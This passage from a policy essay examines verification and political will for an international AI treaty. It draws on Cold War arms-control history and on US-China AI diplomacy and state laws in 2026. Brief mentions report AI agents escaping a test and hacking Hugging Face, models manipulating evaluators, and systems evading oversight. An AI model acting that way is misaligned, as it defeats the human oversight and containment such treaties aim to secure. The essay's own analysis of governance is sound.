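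Scher and colleagues cite the UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea, imposed after it left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), as precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. They are good precedent for Security Council sanctions, because the Council's authority over North Korea never depended on the NPT. They don't support a right of individual treaty members to attack a former member, because its consent to such attacks would have ended with its membership.

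Scher and colleagues also suggest making withdrawal harder in practice. The United States and China could hold remote switches for each other's chips, or keep important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner left the treaty. These measures would work better than a notice period, but each government would have to give others power over its economy long before any dispute arose.

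A state may also decide that it is better off staying in a treaty. In March 2026, a member of Iran's parliament announced a bill to leave the NPT, but Iran had not left by November. An analyst quoted by the German broadcaster DW says that Iran can keep others guessing about its intentions by remaining a member while limiting inspections. Formal notice of withdrawal would remove much of that uncertainty and might provoke another attack. A government with a secret AI project would have the same reason to stay in the AI treaty. It would also keep its seat and, if it were the United States or China, its veto over inspections.

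## Whether political will must come before verification

The MIRI draft would work only while both the United States and China wanted it to, because either could veto an inspection. Verification under the draft would therefore need support from both governments first. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and they want a text ready for when it does.

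The opposite view is that governments refuse limits because they expect a rival to cheat, so better verification could create political will by making an agreement less risky.

### When better inspections change a decision

A simple model shows how both views can be right. Suppose a government compares signing a treaty with continuing to race. It gains b if both sides comply, and it loses L if the other side cheats undetected. If q is the probability of undetected cheating, the government should sign when:

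(1 − q)b > qL, or q < b ÷ (b + L)

If a rival's undetected cheating would harm a government nine times as much as mutual restraint would benefit it, the government can accept a treaty only if the chance of such cheating is below 10%. Inspections lower that chance, so they can lead a government to sign a treaty it would otherwise refuse. But a government that expects to win the race would gain nothing from mutual restraint, or even lose by it, so it would refuse to sign however good the inspections were.

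A government's beliefs about the danger of superintelligence matter as much as the inspections do. A government that shares MIRI's view expects the race to kill everyone, so it should sign even if verification is poor, because a rival's cheating could hardly leave it worse off than racing would. But a government that expects superintelligence to give its owner lasting power over everyone else will demand almost perfect verification.

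In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) similarly argue from the history of weapons treaties that a limit is more likely to succeed the more states want it and the easier it is to carry out. States have been more willing to give up chemical weapons than nuclear ones because chemical weapons are less useful, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible. That is a bad sign for limits on AI, which every major government considers extremely useful.

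A government may have the political will to sign a treaty but not to admit inspectors, or to admit inspectors but not to punish a violator.

### Three inspections or seven

In 1958, an international conference of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a ban on all nuclear tests, with inspections if needed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended testing that autumn and began to negotiate. They did not agree on a treaty until 1963, five years after the experts produced their technical plan.

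The test ban talks stalled over inspections. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to check. The Soviet Union thought the inspectors would be spies. The numbers below come mainly from Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* and Kennedy's 1963 *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*.

| Date | Inspections a year the US wanted | Inspections a year Moscow would accept |
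|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| July 1963 | Dropped the demand to get a partial ban | None |

Better instruments probably explain some of the shift in the American position. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued at the time that advances in detection meant only a few inspections were needed. This supports the view that technical advances can bring governments closer together.

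Other parts of the dispute had little to do with seismology. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered to accept two to four inspections, while Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. No interpreter had been present, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The same history records that in 1962 Kennedy considered backing a British plan partly because he expected Moscow to reject the plan's inspections and take the blame. A government can therefore demand verification to avoid an agreement while appearing to want one.

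In January 1963, the two sides held ten meetings, at which the Soviet delegates handed over a list of 73 seismic stations. The Soviets then ended the talks. In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven inspections "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), shows that the two sides also disagreed about what to settle first. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number before the inspection procedures. Kennedy and Macmillan thought nobody could agree on a number without knowing what the inspectors would be allowed to do.

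They never settled either question. On 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, and ten days later the negotiators initialled a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which took effect in October.

In September 1961, Kennedy and Macmillan offered to ban atmospheric tests without requiring inspections, but Moscow refused. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 and public anger about fallout later made Kennedy and Khrushchev keen to reduce tensions (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, suspected that Khrushchev also wanted to isolate China, which would refuse to sign (U.S. Department of State, *Editorial Note*).

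In this case, the two sides' interests changed first. Existing monitoring methods then limited what the new political will could achieve, so the treaty covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty had serious drawbacks. Kennedy won over his generals by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests, which continued for three decades. Kimball and Boese argue that ending the visible explosions also reduced public pressure for a complete ban.

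### How Moscow came to accept inspectors

The Soviet Union's acceptance of inspections in the INF Treaty began with a change of leader in March 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev took power. In September 1986, his government signed an agreement in Stockholm that allowed other European states, the United States and Canada to inspect military activities on Soviet territory at short notice. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, the same number Khrushchev had offered for detecting nuclear tests.

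Missiles took longer because Moscow would discuss medium-range weapons only as part of a package with long-range weapons and missile defences. In February 1987, Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev urged him to negotiate on medium-range weapons separately. The National Security Archive (2019) notes that Yakovlev's argument was mainly about American politics, since a scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had weakened President Reagan. In the minutes published as the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*, the veteran politician Andrei Gromyko called the move a step backwards but suggested it anyway. Gorbachev's government announced the change two days later.

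Washington presented its verification plan within a week, and by July Moscow had accepted much of it in principle. The Americans had demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, but they then asked for less because their own intelligence agencies and defence companies did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in the United States. The final treaty limited inspections to listed sites.

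Gorbachev also wanted equal treatment. He later said his side had insisted on monitoring a factory in Utah as well as the Soviet one, according to The Moscow Times (2012). By June 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

The INF Treaty's verification system was strong but imperfect. In the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, the CIA's deputy director told senators that the agency could not guarantee there were no hidden Soviet missiles. By May 1988, most senators wanted the treaty enough to accept that doubt, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5.

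In this case, leadership changed first, and then the Soviet Union's view of its interests changed. Verification still mattered, because the treaty would have been hard to get through the Senate without it.

### Experts without a treaty

In the talks on biological weapons, technical work on verification came first. In 1992 and 1993, government experts examined 21 possible ways to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. They concluded that no single method would be enough but that combinations could help. Governments began negotiating in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 they had a compromise text of about 200 pages.

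The United States rejected it that July, six months after George W. Bush took office. Besides the worries about business and biodefence secrets, Daley lists disputes over export controls among the causes. The change of president explains at most part of the rejection, because American companies and agencies had already resisted intrusive visits under Bill Clinton.

Those who put political will first can point out that years of expert work on verification did not produce it, while those who put verification first can reply that the experts never found a method reliable enough to justify opening laboratories to visitors. The case does not settle the question, but it shows that a state may be willing to sign a treaty without being willing to admit inspectors. The United States and the Soviet Union both readily signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, when it contained no inspections,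 even though the Soviet Union was running the largest biological weapons programme in history at the time.

Members did not set up another working group to discuss verification until December 2022.

### The treaty that industry joined

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of political will growing after governments sign an agreement. In March 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but set no limits on the chemicals that damaged it. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed a treaty to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century, before scientists had firmly established what caused the hole.

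Companies had also begun to change their position. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation for years. In 1986, it said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and an American industry group accepted the idea of global limits. Binding rules would stop competitors from selling the cheaper old chemicals. In March 1988, after stronger evidence appeared, DuPont announced it would stop making them.

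In 1990, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals by 2000 and set up a fund for developing countries. The fund started with $160 million and would grow to $240 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Better inspections played almost no part in the Montreal Protocol, which has no inspectorate and relies on countries to report their own production and trade figures. Scientific understanding of the danger changed first. Substitutes then made it cheaper to comply, and they helped more than any other technology.

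AI companies could not give up their main product as easily as DuPont gave up chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which made up only about 2% of its sales. Advanced models are almost the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Existing models and specialised systems could replace more powerful general ones in some work, such as drug discovery, but they would not satisfy a company whose investors are paying for superintelligence. Companies might still prefer a common limit to an exhausting race, as DuPont preferred common rules to being undercut. Governments would then have the companies' support, but they still would not know whether a rival state was complying.

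### New START and what replaced it

New START expired despite having one of the strongest verification systems ever built. It took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each. Negotiators needed almost a year to write the treaty, even with START I to copy and support from both presidents, according to IGCC's *Taking a Deep Breath After New START Treaty Expiration*. The two governments failed to negotiate a successor in the fifteen years after it took effect.

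Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty over American support for Ukraine. Russia stopped sharing data, and the United States responded in kind. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that American officials still found no large violation of the treaty's limits, though they thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of 2024. They relied on satellites and other national technical means to make that judgement.

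In September 2025, Putin offered to respect the limits for another year without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but on 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, he called for a new and better treaty instead. Russia's foreign minister said Moscow would keep its forces steady if Washington did. Asked on 17 February whether there was an informal deal, a senior American official said, "I know of no such agreement" (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, 2026).

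Talks on a successor had still not begun in late September, when the Kremlin said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). On 19 November, the American, Russian and Chinese presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has one sentence on the subject and contains no limits on weapons. The leaders set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

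No binding agreement has replaced New START. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes as a possible opening that Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins arms control talks.

In this case, trust and interests changed first, while the technical methods of verification were still available. Russia became unwilling to accept inspections years before it became unwilling to stay near the treaty's limits. The cost of more weapons may have restrained it as much as the treaty did, but the case shows that an agreement can outlast its inspections for a while. An AI treaty could rely much less on such restraint continuing without inspections, because satellite images can reveal the number of missile silos but not what a chip is computing.

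Governments' readiness to sign says little about what else they will do for a treaty:

| Treaty | Did states accept inspectors? | What happened after a suspected or admitted violation |
|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | It required none | A satellite saw a possible secret test in 1979; nobody faced penalties, and experts still disagree about what it was |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | It required none | Russia admitted the Soviet programme in 1992 and faced no formal penalty |
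| INF Treaty, 1987 | Yes, at listed sites | The US accused Russia in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | It has no inspectorate | Russia missed its 1996 deadline; other countries helped pay to close its factories |
| New START, 2010 | Yes, until 2020 | The US stopped sharing its own data after Russia did |

The will to punish was the weakest of the three. In the two treaties with inspectors, the strongest response to a violation was to stop complying too, which left the violator free of the limits.

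### Starting with an incomplete system

The best evidence for Baker's proposal to start with an incomplete verification system is the IAEA's response to Iraq's secret nuclear programme. After 1991, the agency found that its existing agreements allowed it to take environmental samples and to demand design information earlier, so it could begin without waiting for each state to accept wider powers. An early AI agreement should therefore give its inspectors more authority than they need at first.

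The danger is that some states will exploit gaps in verification before governments close them. Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the NPT. The negotiators who wrote the treaty's safeguards had assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret plants and that most countries could not build them, and it took about twenty years and a war to correct those assumptions.

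A weak system can also satisfy people who would otherwise demand a strong one, as the partial test ban did. Joint technical work carries less of this risk because it involves no promises. Daley points to a group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the 1996 ban on all nuclear tests. He would like AI researchers to do something similar in much shorter cycles. But although the scientists solved most of the technical problem, the political one remained. The US Senate voted the 1996 treaty down in 1999, and it has still not entered into force.

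Scher and colleagues also favour gradual steps, and an appendix to the MIRI draft sets out a staged path from the present to the full agreement. They describe the full agreement as an end goal that nobody will implement tomorrow. A staged approach lets governments test each other's behaviour before they accept the most intrusive rules.

The danger they describe makes this hard to do slowly. They warn that each delay makes it more likely that chips will spread, supply chains will loosen and AI systems will speed up AI research, all of which would make monitoring harder. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. The stages would have to follow one another in months or a few years,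 whereas the nuclear powers took decades.

A rival could also use the early stages to hide chips, as it could with a staged deadline for registering them. Linking the stages in advance would help. For example, declarations could trigger inspections after ninety days unless both powers agree to wait. Otherwise, each stage requires new political will, and the process may stop after the first.

### Waiting for a crisis

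Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argues that rapid progress towards global AI governance may be politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. The Cuban missile crisis and the discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme both support this.

Other crises have led to much less agreement. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Under the plan, no country could have vetoed punishment for violations, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Governments agreed to share more information about nuclear accidents within five months of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, but they didn't adopt a convention on the safety of power stations until 1994. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement more than five years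 after the Covid-19 pandemic began, and they postponed its rules on sharing dangerous germs and the benefits of research on them.

An AI crisis could come too late to prompt a treaty. If the first unmistakable warning is a superintelligence that its makers cannot control, there may be nobody left to negotiate. A smaller disaster might come in time but lead to the wrong treaty. After a cyberattack by AI agents, for instance, governments might regulate the agents companies sell but not training or research. Or they might blame each other. If a Chinese model caused the damage, many American politicians would see that as a reason to build a stronger one first.

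It therefore makes sense to prepare for a crisis rather than wait for one. The IAEA could respond to the discovery in Iraq because it already had inspectors, laboratories and legal agreements. In 1946, negotiators had to design everything while the two main powers were becoming enemies. Baker's incomplete system would be most useful in a crisis, since governments in a hurry will probably use whatever already exists.

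### Agreement without trust

Wagman thinks the United States and China can begin without a crisis or friendly relations. They need only agree that neither would benefit from losing control of systems that can copy themselves, evade oversight, speed up the development of their successors or help cause a biological or cyber catastrophe. They can still disagree about privacy, censorship and the military use of AI.

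The Cold War gives her view considerable support. The test ban followed the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the world came closest to nuclear war. Decades later, Russia stayed near New START's limits while the United States was arming Ukraine. Lamberth and Scharre cite a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that states kept the laws of war largely because they feared retaliation. Violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other, so an agreement that relies on fear of retaliation can collapse after a single breach.

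A pact without trust still needs evidence, and some of Wagman's warning signs would be hard for a rival government to detect. An unusual rise in computing use might be visible from outside, but a model's attempts to manipulate its evaluators, or the share of research that AI does on its own, would show up mainly inside the company. Each government would therefore depend on its rival to report that the rival's own laboratories had reached the point where they must slow down. Independent evaluators inside the companies could help, but Wagman accepts that they do not solve the problem between strategic rivals.

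The pact would also need a penalty that both governments believed would be imposed. Daley suggests extra inspections or a suspension of access to each other's markets. Either would probably work better than threatening to bomb a data centre, because a government could use it without risking nuclear war. But the country imposing a trade penalty would lose money too, and by the time it acted, the other country might already have the model.

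## What governments have agreed and what it shows about their will

Governments have written one binding treaty on AI, but it leaves out almost everything the MIRI draft would regulate. The United States and China have agreed on less: a series of talks, a planned channel for reporting AI incidents and, by the American account, a principle about military use.

### The Council of Europe's convention

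The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. Parties must make sure public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also document risks and, where appropriate, require tests before a system's first use.

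For all other companies, each party chooses its own method and can change it at any time. The EU declared it would rely on the AI Act it had already passed, so the convention adds little for companies in Europe.

Three exemptions remove most of what a treaty on advanced AI would need to cover:

- National defence is outside the convention.
- Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law.
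- It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

A company could therefore train a model far above the MIRI cap, and the convention would normally not apply until the model was available for use. One duty also applies to research, since parties must "as appropriate" tell each other about significant risks to human rights or democracy, including risks that researchers discover.

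The convention requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium on any use of AI that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is the closest the convention comes to a ban. There are no international inspectors. Each party appoints its own overseer and reports to the others within two years, and parties settle disputes by negotiation.

Even these mild terms have attracted few ratifications. The convention needs five, including three from Council of Europe members. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists 21 signatories as of 23 October 2026, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so three of the four ratifications still needed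 must come from members. If signatories supplied those four in December, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027.

China has not signed the convention and took no part in negotiating it. The Council can invite China to join only once the convention is in force, and only if every party agrees. Governments can add agreements to the convention later, as they added the Montreal Protocol to the ozone convention of 1985. But the United States and the Soviet Union had both signed the ozone convention, whereas this one lacks China, one of the two countries that matter most for AI.

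### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. The first meeting, in Beijing, produced new channels for consultation, but DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that specialists were unsure how useful these channels would be.

In September, Chinese and US officials discussed AI during trade talks in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade mechanism. Officials from the two governments had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but they held no second round while Joe Biden was president.

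Trump and Xi then met in Washington from 23 to 25 September. They agreed to hold a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except in what they call the talks. The White House uses "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue".

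The American name is misleading for anyone who has read the treaty proposals, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI, including today's chatbots. The White House said China had also agreed to the new term. Neither statement commits the two countries to discuss limits on superintelligence as the MIRI draft defines it.

The incident channel is equally vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. An attack by an American company's AI agents on a Chinese bank would presumably count. It is less clear whether an escape from a test would count if the agents did no damage in China. That summer, agents in an OpenAI test had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.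 Wagman's pact would need even earlier warnings, about signs inside a laboratory that progress was outpacing the safeguards.

China called its dialogue with the US an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The next round was due in November, but the Reuters report on that month's Shenzhen summit, carried by AsiaOne, does not mention a round. It is therefore unclear whether the dialogue has met since the governments announced it.

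### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

On 20 November, a day after the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He said at one point that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that no major military operation should start without a human. The first version would cover a drone that chooses its own target, but the second might not, because choosing a target may not count as starting a major operation.

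Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment in Lima in November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published it. Trump and Xi's commitment covers much more, but its wording comes from an American official's television interview. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new commitment will work.

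The commitment would also be very hard to check. An outside observer who sees a missile launch cannot tell whether an officer weighed the decision or pressed a button because the software recommended it. The commitment may still be useful if commanders on both sides follow it for their own reasons, since neither government wants a machine to start a war by mistake.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for managing AI safety. The Reuters report does not use that phrase, but it says the military understanding included "other safeguards", so the two reports may describe the same understanding. Without an official text or confirmation from a major news agency, the guardrails should not count as a separate agreement.

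### What earlier channels led to

Some commentators have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Washington and Moscow set up the original hotline, a teletype link, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which the Americans had needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. Later agreements specified what the two sides should tell each other.

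| Arrangement | What it provided | What it achieved | What it did not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | A direct link between the two governments | Helped leaders explain their actions during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war | Limit any weapons; the Soviet nuclear arsenal more than tripled by 1972 |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Immediate notice of an unexplained incident that risked a nuclear detonation and war | Defined the events each side had to report | Give either side a right to investigate |
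| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Rules for ships and aircraft that met at sea, with yearly reviews | Made dangerous encounters less common | Limit either navy; Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American ones in 1988 |
| Nuclear risk reduction centres, 1987 | Permanent offices in Washington and Moscow to exchange notices | Carried the notifications for the INF, START and New START treaties | Keep Russia sending New START data after 2023 |

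The hotline and the partial test ban both followed from the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline opened a few weeks after negotiators finished the ban, so it did not cause the ban. The first limits on American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces came nine years later, which shows that a communication channel can work well for years without leading to restraint.

The Incidents at Sea agreement is a better model for AI in one way, because it dealt with specific dangerous acts and gave the navies a regular meeting where they could raise complaints. But each captain could see what the other ship had done, whereas an AI company's near-accident usually happens on its own computers, so a rival government may never learn of it.

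The risk reduction centres offer the most hope for a future treaty. They opened in 1988 and soon began carrying INF notices. Under New START alone, the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. An AI channel could later carry declarations of training runs and chip transfers in the same way, with its staff and equipment already in place. Such a channel would be a useful part of Baker's incomplete verification system. Still, the centres became important to arms control because the treaties specified what they had to send.

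Relations between Washington and Beijing suggest a more basic problem, which is that one side may refuse to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A channel for AI incidents would need a duty to answer, such as the 36-hour limit in the MIRI draft. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the two countries also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The memorandum might help if it made officials more willing to answer.

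### What leaders, companies and voters want

Many governments now talk about AI in much the same terms as the treaty's supporters. In September 2026, Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, but he also reports that Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it.

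Signatories give up very little by signing a declaration, and none of the leading AI developers is based in Finland or Norway. Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown in September, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). These slowdowns are stronger evidence of will than a declaration because slowing down costs money. But a company can reverse its decision at any time, and Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

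Xi said at the Washington summit that AI should always be under human control. Earlier that month, Trump had said, "Whoever wins with AI wins". A president who believes this has little reason to accept mutual restraint. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

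Their behaviour fits her description. The United States tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting. After the meeting, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump reportedly wants to leave AI regulation as it is.

American voters are more worried than this policy suggests. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast. That concern gives politicians some room to act, but people who think AI is moving too fast may still oppose Chinese inspectors in American data centres. Even public support for a particular treaty may not be enough to get it through the Senate. The Senate approved the partial nuclear test ban in September 1963, when polls found that about 80% of Americans favoured it, but rejected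 the complete ban in 1999 despite similar support.

### Powers that a treaty could use

Governments have gained more control over AI companies through domestic measures than through diplomacy. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes both measures and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

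This shows that an American government can quickly halt the use of a model when it wants to. It is less useful as a precedent for a training cap, because officials stepped in after the company had finished training. A foreign government would also learn little from it. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

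Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public generative AI services that could influence opinion. The reviews focus on content, including politically sensitive answers. Like the American framework, they concern models that a company wants to release, and neither system gives the other country's officials a role.

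Some American states have gone further than Washington in writing permanent rules:

| State law | What large developers must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo independent audits every year | From 2028 |

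The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the reporting deadlines, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit requirement. These state laws could directly help an incident channel, because the US government can warn China only about accidents it knows of. The states would have to pass company reports to the federal government quickly. Some reports would still arrive too late for an emergency, because an attack by AI agents could spread around the world in less than 72 hours.

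The Illinois audits come closer to what a treaty needs, since they will get companies used to having outsiders check their work. But an auditor who answers to Illinois does not prove anything to China. None of the three laws requires a company to register its chips or stop a training run.

### Two-thirds of the Senate

An American president would need the approval of two-thirds of the senators present to ratify a full AI treaty. If all 100 voted, 34 could block it. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a treaty would need support from both.

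| Treaty | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban, 1963 | 80 | 19 | Approved |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | 93 | 5 | Approved |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 74 | 26 | Approved |
| Comprehensive test ban, 1999 | 48 | 51 | Rejected |
| New START, 2010 | 71 | 26 | Approved |

New START passed the Senate with only six votes to spare, though it mostly continued a kind of verification that senators had accepted before. To approve the MIRI draft, they would have to accept a Chinese veto, limits on America's most valuable companies and a right for China to bomb American data centres in some circumstances. It is hard to imagine 67 senators voting for that unless their view of the danger changed greatly.

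A president has options other than a treaty. Congress approved SALT I in 1972 through a joint resolution, which needed only a majority in each house. But a 1961 law says the president cannot commit the United States to militarily significant limits on its armed forces or armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers would probably argue over whether a cap on privately owned AI chips is such a limit. Congress would in any case have to pass laws to enforce the cap and let foreign inspectors into private data centres. It passed similar laws for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

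Presidents can also make some agreements alone, but their successors can abandon them just as easily, as Trump did with the 2015 Iran deal. The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement survived without a Senate vote because they required little and both sides kept finding them useful.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree there, without Senate approval, on which AI incidents to report, how quickly to report them, and who must respond.
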